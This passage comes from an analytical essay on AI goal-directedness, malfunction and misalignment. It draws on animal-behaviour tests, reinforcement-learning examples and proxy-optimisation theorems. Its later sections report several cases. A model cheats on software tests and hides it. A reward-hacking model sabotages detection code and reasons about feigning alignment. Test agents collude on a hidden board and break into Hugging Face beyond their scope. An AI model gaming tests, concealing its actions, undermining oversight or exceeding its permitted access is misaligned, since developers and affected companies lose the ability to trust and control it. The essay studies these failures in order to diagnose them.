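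ln [P(turn | the mouse is after the cheese) ÷ P(turn | it turns at random)].

If the mouse turns towards the cheese nine times in ten, the best prediction gives that turn a probability of 0.9, and the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37. A mouse that turned at random would score 0, and one that always turned towards the cheese would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object with three examples involving mazes. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. A stone in a maze cannot move, so its behaviour is trivially the best it can manage. If the maze contains a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, random turns are as good a way of reaching the hole as any. The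 measure gives a score of 0 where a system cannot affect the outcome, so the stone does not count as seeking cheese. But a mouse searching desperately for cheese that isn't there also gets 0, as would a salmon whose stream had dried up.

Putting some cheese in the maze and seeing what the mouse does would address this problem, but not Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection, that we can always describe a goal more finely. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or later, or only for the protein. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason not to look for a single measure of how goal-directed a chatbot is. It matters less if we only want to know which of two stated goals fits the chatbot better, because we can build a situation in which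 the two goals would lead to different actions.

Psychologists who study animals have used a stricter standard, which Okasha takes from Anthony Dickinson. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make that food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, the pressing is a habit. Dickinson also requires the rat to adjust if the food comes to depend on a different action. Okasha finds this second requirement too demanding, since an animal might act on something like a desire without being able to learn what causes what. Both tests are still useful for judging fit, because they show whether an action depends on the value of its result and on whether it still produces that result.

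### Learning from what comes later

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, tries to distinguish agents from other systems by how they learned. He starts from Fred Dretske's account, on which a creature acts if it has learned to produce a behaviour in response to an internal state, partly because that state indicates something about the creature's surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition.

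AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also fits Dretske's account. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the training program shows the network a picture, supplies the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label more likely. Some internal pattern comes to indicate pandas, and training connects that pattern to the output "panda" because it indicates them. Butlin thinks AlexNet has a function but, like a heart, pursues no goal, so Dretske's account must leave something out.

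What it leaves out, he argues, is sensitivity to what an output brings about later. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system's action affects the situation it faces next, and the system learns from rewards that may arrive several steps later. Q-learning, one of Butlin's examples, keeps an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

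reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − (old estimate),

where γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

In a small game, the player can either pick up a gem worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error. The first time the system opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the gem can never exceed 1, so the system will come to prefer the door, even though opening it earns no points.

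Butlin calls an output *instrumental* if the system produces it because of what it contributes to success over a whole episode. On his view, an entity is an agent if and only if it learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to this contribution. A program that plans a route on a map its programmers gave it is not an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent either, because its choices do not change the situation it faces. A network that learned by reinforcement remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, since its past learning still explains what it does.

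Butlin's most doubtful verdict concerns mimics. Suppose engineers record every move of a reinforcement learning agent and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it exactly. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because it was trained only to match the recorded moves, regardless of what they led to. If the copying is perfect, the two frozen networks will behave identically in every situation, including new ones, so no behavioural experiment could tell them apart. Butlin's distinction therefore helps explain why a system behaves as it does, but it does not help predict what the system will do.

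A chatbot has usually had both kinds of training. In pre-training, the network receives the actual next token whatever it predicted, and any effect its prediction might have on later text is left out. Butlin therefore holds that a network with only pre-training is not an agent. When people use such a network, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but the network had no chance to learn to exploit this during training.

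Reinforcement learning can make a word more probable because of what follows it. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 correctly in 40 per cent of its answers when it gives the result at once, and in 90 per cent when it opens with "First" and writes out the steps. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, answers that open with "First" earn 0.9 on average, and the others earn 0.4. Training then makes "First" more probable, even if most people in the training text gave the result at once.

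Butlin mentions models with this further training but does not assess them separately. Under his criterion, whether they qualify as agents depends on what counts as an output. If each token is an output, the model has learned to produce some tokens for the sake of later ones, so it qualifies. If the whole answer is a single output, the model has learned only which answers score well, as with the slot machines, so it does not. Butlin treats the whole sentence as the output when he discusses translation software. A model more clearly qualifies if developers train it on long tasks in which it runs a command, reads the result, runs another and earns a reward only at the end, because its commands affect what it reads next whichever way outputs are defined.

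Butlin also allows that some of an agent's outputs are not actions. The same chatbot might ask a customer for her travel dates because such questions led to better-rated conversations in training, and answer "Warsaw" only because that word often follows the question. Only the question about dates would be an action in his sense. The goose's pull would not be an action either if learning played no part in it, but it still fits its circumstances.

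### Changing the situation

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), distinguishes systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. It proposes to tell them apart by intervention. If a mechanism keeps a system on course for a goal, then interfering with the route, the goal or the mechanism should have different effects.

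Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several tests of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They then mirrored the grids, rotated them, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A system that had only learned to head right, as the CoinRun agents may have done, would have gone the wrong way in the mirrored grids.

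In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It did so and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Some of those pick-ups may have been accidental, if the key lay near the model's path. A cleaner test offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. A model that ignored the key should have taken each route about half the time, but this model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent), though with about 100 pairs of runs, chance could easily produce that gap.

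The useless key corresponds to the missing egg. Fetching a key suited the grids with a door, and some of that behaviour continued in grids without one. In those grids, though, the model left the key alone in most runs and reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of them.

A wrong move may still be aimed at the goal, because the model may have represented the grid incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where it placed itself and the goal. The reconstructed maps were coarse, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. When a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's map, we should look for the fault in how the model represents its surroundings. Probes alone cannot show whether the model uses these maps.

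Persistence may also work differently in a language model from how it works in an animal. An agent ought to keep a goal until it has achieved it or found it to be impossible, and then drop it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) takes this standard from earlier work by Cohen and Levesque. It presents evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, keep a goal by repeatedly working it out from the text in front of them, rather than by carrying one stored record of it from step to step. If so, an engineer who deletes or rewrites the instruction halfway through a task should see the behaviour change almost at once. If the behaviour continues, something else is sustaining it, perhaps the model's own earlier text or a habit from training.

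### Whose ends the action serves

A move towards the goal square serves an end that the researchers chose, whereas the goose seems to retrieve eggs for an end of her own. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces this contrast back through Kant to Aristotle. A knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, but an organism's activity seems to be directed at its own growth, survival and reproduction. The organisational account of function explains the difference by the organism's need to maintain itself.

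Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies this idea to AI. A thirsty animal looks for water, but a drying river does nothing to refill itself. He thinks current AI systems are like the river. If the power to a data centre failed, the system would stop without trying to restore it. He calls AI systems *allopoietic*, because they produce something other than themselves, and *allotelic*, because any goals they form are subordinate to goals someone else has given them. Training can give them *acquired preferences* for some answers over others, but they have no inherent values, because nothing that happens in a conversation is good or bad for them.

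One reply to Heylighen is that artifacts could maintain themselves. A robot vacuum cleaner already drives back to its charger when its battery is low, and engineers could build one that also replaced its own worn parts. Heylighen could say that it would still do this for the sake of its owner's floors. But sheepdogs also exist in their present form because they are useful to farmers, and nobody concludes that a sheepdog drinks for the farmer's sake. If organisms have their own ends because they maintain themselves, a machine that really depended on maintaining itself would seem to have its own ends too, whatever its makers wanted. Heylighen's argument is therefore stronger for present systems than for machines in general.

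Pursuing a goal also probably has little to do with self-maintenance. Pacific salmon swim upstream to breed and die soon afterwards, so a creature can pursue a goal that destroys it. A sleeping person's body heals cuts and regulates its temperature, which helps to maintain her, but she isn't pursuing anything. Butlin's account of agency does not mention survival. One of his examples of an agent is a network that learned to play Atari games for points, and losing a game did not harm it.

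Heylighen concludes that we need not worry about AI systems wanting to dominate people, because such desires come from competing to survive. This does not follow from the claim that AI systems get their ends from others. The model in the grid had no use for a key except to reach a square the researchers had chosen, and it fetched the key every time. Staying switched on could become useful to a system in the same way if its task required it. The researchers' prompt had explained what keys and doors do, so the experiment shows only that an end supplied by others is enough to produce intermediate ones. Heylighen also argues against such scenarios on the grounds that no possible computer could evaluate every consequence of its actions against a complete list of values, but the model fetched the key without needing such a list.

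The contrast with organisms is less secure than it looks. Okasha suspects that biologists may be projecting goals onto nature. He points out that the processes they call goal-directed, such as a tadpole's development and a bird's migration, work in different ways, and that people see purposes everywhere from an early age. He thinks the best hope for treating goals as real is to show that these processes share an inner representation of the end. By that standard, a network that represents the location of its goal and uses this to choose its moves might more plausibly have a goal than a tadpole does.

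Nahas takes the opposite view, that we can make sense of purposes only by starting from living agents. But even those who agree with him disagree about what makes an organism an agent. According to what he calls the autonomy theory, it is the way the organism physically sustains itself. He prefers the ecological account, which starts from agency as something we can observe, and he adds that an agent is a system that pursues a particular way of life.

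We can judge whether an action fits its circumstances without settling this dispute. The travel company needs to know whether its assistant's answers follow the real fares, and it can test this without knowing whether the end belongs to the assistant, the company or the customer. The dispute matters more if someone claims that an outcome is good or bad *for* the system, since a test of fares could not support that claim.

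### A checklist

One should write down what counts as success before testing, then change one thing at a time. One should also repeat each test, because a chatbot's wording is partly random.

| Change in the situation | What to observe | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; repeat the task | How often the action succeeds | If success is no more common than guessing would produce, it was luck |
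| Change the fact that makes the action right, such as the fare | Whether the action changes with it | If it does, present control; if it stays the same, a fit to past circumstances or an accident of training |
| Move or remove the object halfway through | Whether the system corrects its course, stops or carries on | Correcting or stopping for that reason shows feedback; carrying on suggests a routine |
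| Mirror the layout or block the usual route | Whether the system still reaches the outcome | If it does, it is not relying on one fixed path; if not, it may lack the skill or be pursuing something else |
| Make the outcome worthless, or arrange for it to have happened already | Whether the system still acts | If it does, the action is probably a habit |
| Add something that used to be useful, such as a key without a door | Whether the system goes for it more often than in a matching case without it | If it does, past usefulness still influences the action |
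| Delete or rewrite the instruction | Whether the behaviour changes | If it does, the instruction was guiding it; if not, look for the cause in earlier text or in training |

No test in the table can distinguish one of Butlin's agents from a perfect mimic. Telling them apart requires the training records, which show whether the system was ever rewarded for the consequences of its outputs.

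## Telling a malfunction from a wrong objective

A customer asks the travel company's assistant what her flight to Rome costs. The right answer is €94, but the assistant says €89. A test can show that the answer doesn't follow the real fare, but the company also needs to know what to repair, and quite different faults could produce the same wrong number:

- Engineers compressed the network's weights, and it now misreads some digits.
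- The airline has changed the layout of its price list. The new layout never occurred in training, and the assistant gets some fares too low and others too high.
- Reviewers gave higher marks in training to answers that pleased customers, and low fares pleased them.
- Training rewarded only correct fares, but the flight the customer wanted was always first in the list. Now it is third, and the first flight costs €89.
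- The assistant takes off €5 whenever a customer's name contains the letter "ő". No name in training contained it, so training neither rewarded nor discouraged this.
- The company never said whether a price should include its €5 booking fee, and decided that it should only after customers complained.

The standard for judging the assistant is what training selected under historical accounts, and what the company offers it for under intention-based accounts. The misread digits are the only case in which both standards lead to the same verdict without qualification.

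| Cause | Historical accounts | Intention-based accounts | Observation that distinguishes it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A part fails | Malfunction | Malfunction | The version the company released answers the same question correctly | Restore the old weights |
| Conditions differ from those in training | No malfunction, because the conditions are not Normal | Failure if the company offered the system for these conditions, otherwise misuse | Answers become right again under the old conditions, and the errors follow no other rule | Train on the new conditions or exclude them from the offer |
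| The training criterion departs from the intention | Success | Failure of design | The wrong answer scores higher on the criterion than the right one | Change the criterion and retrain |
| The criterion was right, but the learned disposition follows something correlated with it | Success or failure, depending on how one describes what training selected | Failure | The right answer scores higher, but the system consistently follows the other feature | Add training examples that separate the two |
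| The behaviour is a by-product | Neither success nor failure | A defect if it does harm | The behaviour made no difference to the score in training, and often disappears in a network trained from other random weights | Penalise it, or remove the part that produces it |
| Nobody stated the intention, or someone revised it afterwards | Whatever the training criterion implies | No failure by the standard in force at the time | The dated statement of purpose does not rule the answer out | Write the standard down and apply it from then on |

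The company should start with the easiest checks, which are reading its own statement of purpose and asking the released version the same question. Telling a wrong criterion from a correlated feature takes more work, because someone has to score both answers on the training criterion. Suppose the reward model scores "€89" at 0.7 and "€94" at 0.4. The criterion is then at fault, and more training on it will make the assistant worse. If the scores are 0.2 and 0.9, the criterion is fine, and the engineers should look for a feature that correlated with the right answer in training. The failure is goal misgeneralisation if the assistant competently pursues that feature.

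Faults can also occur together. Compression might damage a part that had kept the assistant from reading off the first flight. In that case, the released version would answer correctly and restoring its weights would solve the immediate problem, but the tendency to read off the first flight would remain.

### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that software, strictly speaking, cannot break, which challenges any diagnosis that one of its parts has failed. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An individual artifact *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type, as an old, cracked windscreen wiper does. It *misfunctions* if it does its job but has a harmful side effect that normal examples of the type don't have. Their example is a film camera that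 takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer.

Whole types can misfunction too. One type of gas cooker cooked food properly but scorched the kitchen floor because it had no adequate heat shield under the oven. Floridi and colleagues do not count pollution from combustion-engine cars as a misfunction as long as no comparable car avoids it. They expect this judgement to change as cleaner cars become available at similar cost.

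They argue that because copies of a program are alike, when one copy fails where the others work, the fault is in the hardware that runs it. If every copy fails, none is doing worse than its type, so none is dysfunctioning, and the fault is in the design. In 2008, for example, every copy of an update to the online game EVE Online used the same file name as a file that Windows needed to start up, and thousands of computers would not start. On their view, a type of software can misfunction only in a loose sense, by comparison with another possible program that does the same job without the side effect.

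Floridi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a program that is meant to multiply two numbers but that its programmer mistakenly wrote to add them. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12. They say that, strictly speaking, we should judge it against addition, which it performs perfectly. But this takes the standard from what the program does, and by that standard no program could ever be wrong. Given 2 and 2, the program returns 4, and it is useful to be able to say that it got the product right by luck. They accept that something has gone wrong, but hold the programmer responsible rather than the program.

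De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that the argument treats software as a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls a machine. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people and processes come between writing a program and running it. A program's performance can therefore vary even when the hardware works and the design has no errors. They add that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed or who could have foreseen it.

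This reply is even stronger for neural networks, because nobody writes the weights. The argument about copies still shows, though, that if every copy of the assistant outputs €89, replacing one copy with another will not help. Whether the compressed network dysfunctions depends on how we define its type. If it is a new type, all its copies misread the same digits and none of them dysfunctions. If it is the same assistant as before, because the company still offers it for the same purpose, it has become worse at its job than the version the company tested. The second description suits a customer better, because the customer did not order a new type.

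### When the reward confuses means with ends

When the training criterion is at fault, the network itself may be working properly, and the criterion may be only slightly wrong. The true reward, r, measures what people want for its own sake, and r̂ is the reward used in training. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when r̂ also rewards things that people want only as a means. For example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

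Their main example has three states. The agent earns 0 in the *common state*, −1 at the *instrumental goal*, which is only a means, and a large reward M at the *terminal goal*, which is what people want. At each step the agent can move or stay. A move from the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε and leads to the instrumental goal. A move from there always leads to the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state.

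With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step at each goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 over those 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, which an agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

The *value* V of a state measures how good it is to be there, counting the rewards that an agent acting optimally can expect later. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from shifts and changes of scale,

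r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV.

For a β of 0.1, the numbers are as follows, with the value of the common state set to 0.

| State | True reward r | Value V | Training reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

The training reward is still far higher for the terminal goal than for anything else. But an agent that always moves now earns 0.96 + 19.98 = 20.94 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal earns 0.96 at every step. Training that maximises r̂ will therefore produce an agent that stays, and its average true reward is −1, the worst possible. With these numbers, the same happens for any β above about 0.06. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, ruins performance in this example if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

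By the training criterion, this agent does nearly five times as well as it would by moving on. Only r̂ needs repair, although an engineer watching the agent might suspect that its planning mechanism is broken.

The way people compare examples can lead to reward being conflated with value. A person shown two short clips of an agent's behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but a common method of learning rewards from such choices assumes that they reflect only the rewards earned within the clips. Marklund and colleagues show that, given enough single-step clips from a shared starting point, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward, which corresponds to a β of 1. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

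Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. An earlier program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle earned rewards for getting closer to its destination, and ended up circling it. Both are cases of reward hacking, as is the well-known example of the racing boat that kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the lap.

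The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to the most rewarding states but can easily stay in merely promising ones. If the agent could always leave the common state on its first attempt, always moving would earn about 6.4 in training reward per step, and a β of 0.1 would do no harm. They also acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their formula exactly.

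### When the criterion leaves something out

A training criterion can depart from the intention in other ways. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, cites a classification by Pan and colleagues. A criterion may give the right considerations the wrong weights, such as counting an answer's politeness more than its accuracy. It may measure something other than the intended quality, such as customer satisfaction instead of correct fares. Or it may measure the right thing over too narrow a range, such as correct fares for European flights only.

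Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a training criterion that leaves out some considerations. In their model, true utility depends on every feature of the world, but the training criterion, or proxy, depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. They prove that if optimising the proxy settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could still raise the proxy by taking resources from an omitted feature.

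Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features. To apply it to a chatbot, let x measure how pleasant its answers are and y how accurate. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is

2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20.

Suppose the chatbot starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true utility of 6. If its makers optimise only for pleasantness, y falls to 0 and x rises to about 4.25, so true utility falls to about 4.25. The highest true utility they could have reached is about 6.64, with x and y each at about 3.32.

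But if the chatbot starts at x = 2 and y = 2, with a true utility of 4, the same optimisation again ends at 4.25, which is a slight improvement. The proxy is equally incomplete in both cases, but whether optimising it does harm depends on the starting point and on how bad the neglected feature can get. If accuracy could fall to −10, say because wrong answers can be worse than none, true utility would end at about −5.7.

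Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which true utility must eventually fall below any chosen level, provided that the lower limit of some omitted feature is low enough. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set. Neth objects that the theorem shows only that optimisation would be harmful *if* the lower limits were low, and they might not be. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, although optimising a proxy can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

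Neth suggests a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. The chatbot that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, but the one that starts at 2 and 2 does not. Once we know that optimisation drives omitted features to their minimum, assuming Actual Balance nearly amounts to assuming the harm it is supposed to explain. Its advantage is that people can judge whether it holds. The travel company may not be able to measure accuracy well, but it can say whether it prefers its present assistant to a delightful one whose fares are never right.

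These results concern where optimisation eventually ends up and do not show how soon the harm begins. Neth cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) with learned reward models in which, as expected, performance by a more trustworthy standard first rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. This suggests stopping early, which Neth considers a plausible remedy if people can tell when things are getting worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also lists limiting how hard a system optimises among the remedies for a misspecified objective. Neither measure corrects the criterion. To do that, one has to know what is wrong with it. For example, adding a missing feature would not help in the three-state example, where r̂ already covers every state and the fault is that it rewards a means.

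### What counts as misalignment

People often call all such failures "misalignment", but they use the word in different ways. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system causes harm without knowing that it will, the paper calls this a mistake. For example, an AI system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

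They draw the line here because mistakes and misalignment call for different precautions. Ordinary testing and safety engineering work well against mistakes, whereas a misaligned system needs monitoring and restrictions like those a company would apply to an employee it did not trust. This is a sensible way to choose precautions, but it does not identify the cause of the harm. An assistant may be given the correct fare of €94 and still say €89, either because reviewers rewarded low fares or because accuracy and low fares went together in training. Both cases could count as misalignment, but they need different repairs.

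Shah, Irpan and colleagues also use "knowingly" broadly, to include cases in which a model has an "instinctive" bias and cases in which training has taught it to believe that a harmful action is good. To apply the definition to the assistant, one could look for the figure €94 in its internal activity when it answers €89. Finding it would suggest more than a simple misreading, but information present in a network may not affect its answer.

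*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares some other definitions of misalignment. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call an AI system's goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. To apply Carlsmith's definition, one first has to establish whether the objectives caused the behaviour, because damaged weights can produce exactly the same behaviour as a bad objective.

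"Misalignment" is also commonly used much more broadly. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that some researchers call a system misaligned whenever it falls short of fully competent performance, while others mean that it makes harmful social trends worse, or that it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. Misreading digits is misalignment only in the first sense. Jha and colleagues point out that the choice of definition affects policy. Making a chatbot invent fewer facts is an improvement if the danger is incompetence, but if the danger is a capable system with the wrong aims, it may make that system more effective.

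Most of these definitions refer to what people intended, but Großmann (2026) objects in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that intentions are too easy to reconstruct in hindsight. If nobody fixes the intention in advance, almost any harmful result can later count as "unintended", and misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000, as its makers wished. If transformers later did severe harm, a definition based on consequences would make the system misaligned. Großmann compares this with the law of negligence, which judges an action by what one could have known at the time.

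The complaint is right about diagnosis, so the travel company should not call a price that omits the booking fee a malfunction. But nobody can list every unwanted result in advance. Floridi and colleagues point out that a full description of the camera's function would have to specify that it takes pictures without burning the user, giving off smoke, making distracting noises "and so on". They treat such requirements as constraints on how an artifact should do its job. Some constraints are so obvious that a customer may rely on them even though no one wrote them down. To guard against hindsight, the company could describe the situation to people who don't know how it turned out and ask whether the action would be acceptable.

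### Means that nobody asked for

An AI system may also do unintended things because they help it reach an intended end. The usual examples are acquiring resources, gaining power and avoiding shutdown, which are useful for many ends. Fourie argues that such *instrumental goals* are not malfunctions. Aristotle held that if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, and he called this kind of necessity hypothetical because it depends on the end. Similarly, if training rewards long-range planning and people then use the system where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to reach its end, even if no designer mentioned them. Fourie adds that other instrumental behaviour arises by accident, when training, users' requests and infrastructure combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Fourie thinks that engineers cannot eliminate either kind like a software bug and should manage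 both instead.

Historical accounts support part of this. If acquiring resources led to higher rewards in training, it is a selected effect, and a system that does it is working as training shaped it to. But it may still be a failure. Suppose the travel company's assistant gets a customer a cheap seat by cancelling another customer's booking. The cancellation serves the goal the company gave the assistant but violates a constraint that any customer would take for granted. Floridi and colleagues could call it a misfunction, since another assistant could find cheap seats without cancelling anyone's booking.

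"Necessary" is also often too strong. A house needs building material, but a system can usually reach its end without taking over more computers, even if they would help. Fourie's own proposals include shortening the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need to acquire resources or preserve itself. That need therefore depends heavily on the design. Fourie is right, though, that patching each unwanted means as it appears is not enough, because the end that made it useful is still there. It is better to change the end, the planning period or the actions available to the system.

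### A test result with three values

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the testing software, obtained answers it was not supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done. It did so at the highest rate recorded for any publicly tested model. METR therefore had to decide how to count the attempts in which the model cheated.

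| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

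The first and last figures use different standards of success. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model did the intended task, and counting it as success measures how often the model got a passing score. Neither shows how often the model could have done the task honestly, because an attempt in which it cheats doesn't show whether it could have succeeded without cheating. Excluding those attempts would give that rate if the remaining tasks were typical, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

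The published evidence does not show why the model cheats. OpenAI's training may have rewarded similar tricks because automatic checks failed to catch them, which would mean the training criterion was wrong. Or the checks may have caught every trick, and the model learned to make tests pass because that usually went together with solving the task. The model hid its cheating, which is evidence against the idea that the testers forgot to state a rule, though it could also have learned to hide things because concealment earned rewards. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing which tricks occurred in training and how they were scored.

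### Reward hacking that spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic did control the training. They gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed this kind of cheating. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected.

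They then tested it for misconduct that the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. After further training with human feedback on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

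The cheating is a clear case of a wrong criterion, because the researchers knew it earned rewards. The sabotage is harder to classify. It wasn't rewarded in training, so it might be a by-product of learning to cheat. But training might instead have selected a more general disposition, such as a tendency to get around the developers' wishes, and the sabotage would then be another expression of it.

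When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewards for cheating were the same, so they cannot explain the sabotage by themselves. What the model learned from them also depended on whether the instructions had presented cheating as forbidden. This result fits both explanations. If the sabotage was a by-product, the new instructions broke its connection with cheating. If it expressed a more general disposition, cheating no longer required that disposition under the new instructions.

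The experiment shows that reward hacking can spread in this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where the tricks would work. It also gives a reason to correct the criterion early, because penalising bad behaviour in conversations afterwards reduced it only in situations like those where it was penalised.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

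In July 2026, during a test of their computer security skills, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

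According to Großmann, METR called this a "misalignment incident" and found that agents had recognised the attack as unintended but carried on. One agent noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope. But it also noted that the task was impossible and that other agents were breaking in, and concluded that they should continue.

Some rows of the diagnostic table do not apply to this incident. OpenAI did not invent the limit afterwards, since an agent stated it during the attack. A fault in one copy cannot explain what some 700 agents did, although damage to a model they all shared might. The incident fits Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment well, because agents continued doing something harmful after recognizing that it was outside the developer's intent.

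The isolation also failed. This is a separate fault, judged by whether the isolation kept the agents apart as engineers intended. If it had worked as designed in earlier tests and then stopped, it malfunctioned. If the design had always left a way through, every test that used it had the same weakness, and fixing the isolation for this test alone would not be enough. Either way, better isolation would make another attack less likely without changing what the agents tend to do.

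The findings do not show why the agents had this tendency. Training may have rewarded high scores however agents obtained them, which would explain their interest in the scorer. Another possible explanation is that training rewarded only permitted solutions but never included a task that was impossible within the rules. Agents could then have learned to keep going until they succeeded, because doing so never conflicted with following the rules during training. An agent's written account of its reasons is also not a complete record of what produced its actions.

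OpenAI could test these explanations by using its training criterion to score two runs of a task that is impossible within the rules. In one run, the agent stops at the limit and reports that it cannot go on. In the other, it breaks the rules and succeeds. If breaking the rules scores higher, OpenAI has to change the criterion. If stopping scores higher, the agents need practice on tasks where giving up is the right result.

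## Using evolution to predict what training produces

OpenAI can score two runs against its training criterion because it already has the agents and the criterion. Nobody can do this for a system that does not exist yet. People who want to know what training will produce in more capable systems therefore look for a precedent, and many of them choose human evolution. Their argument has five steps:

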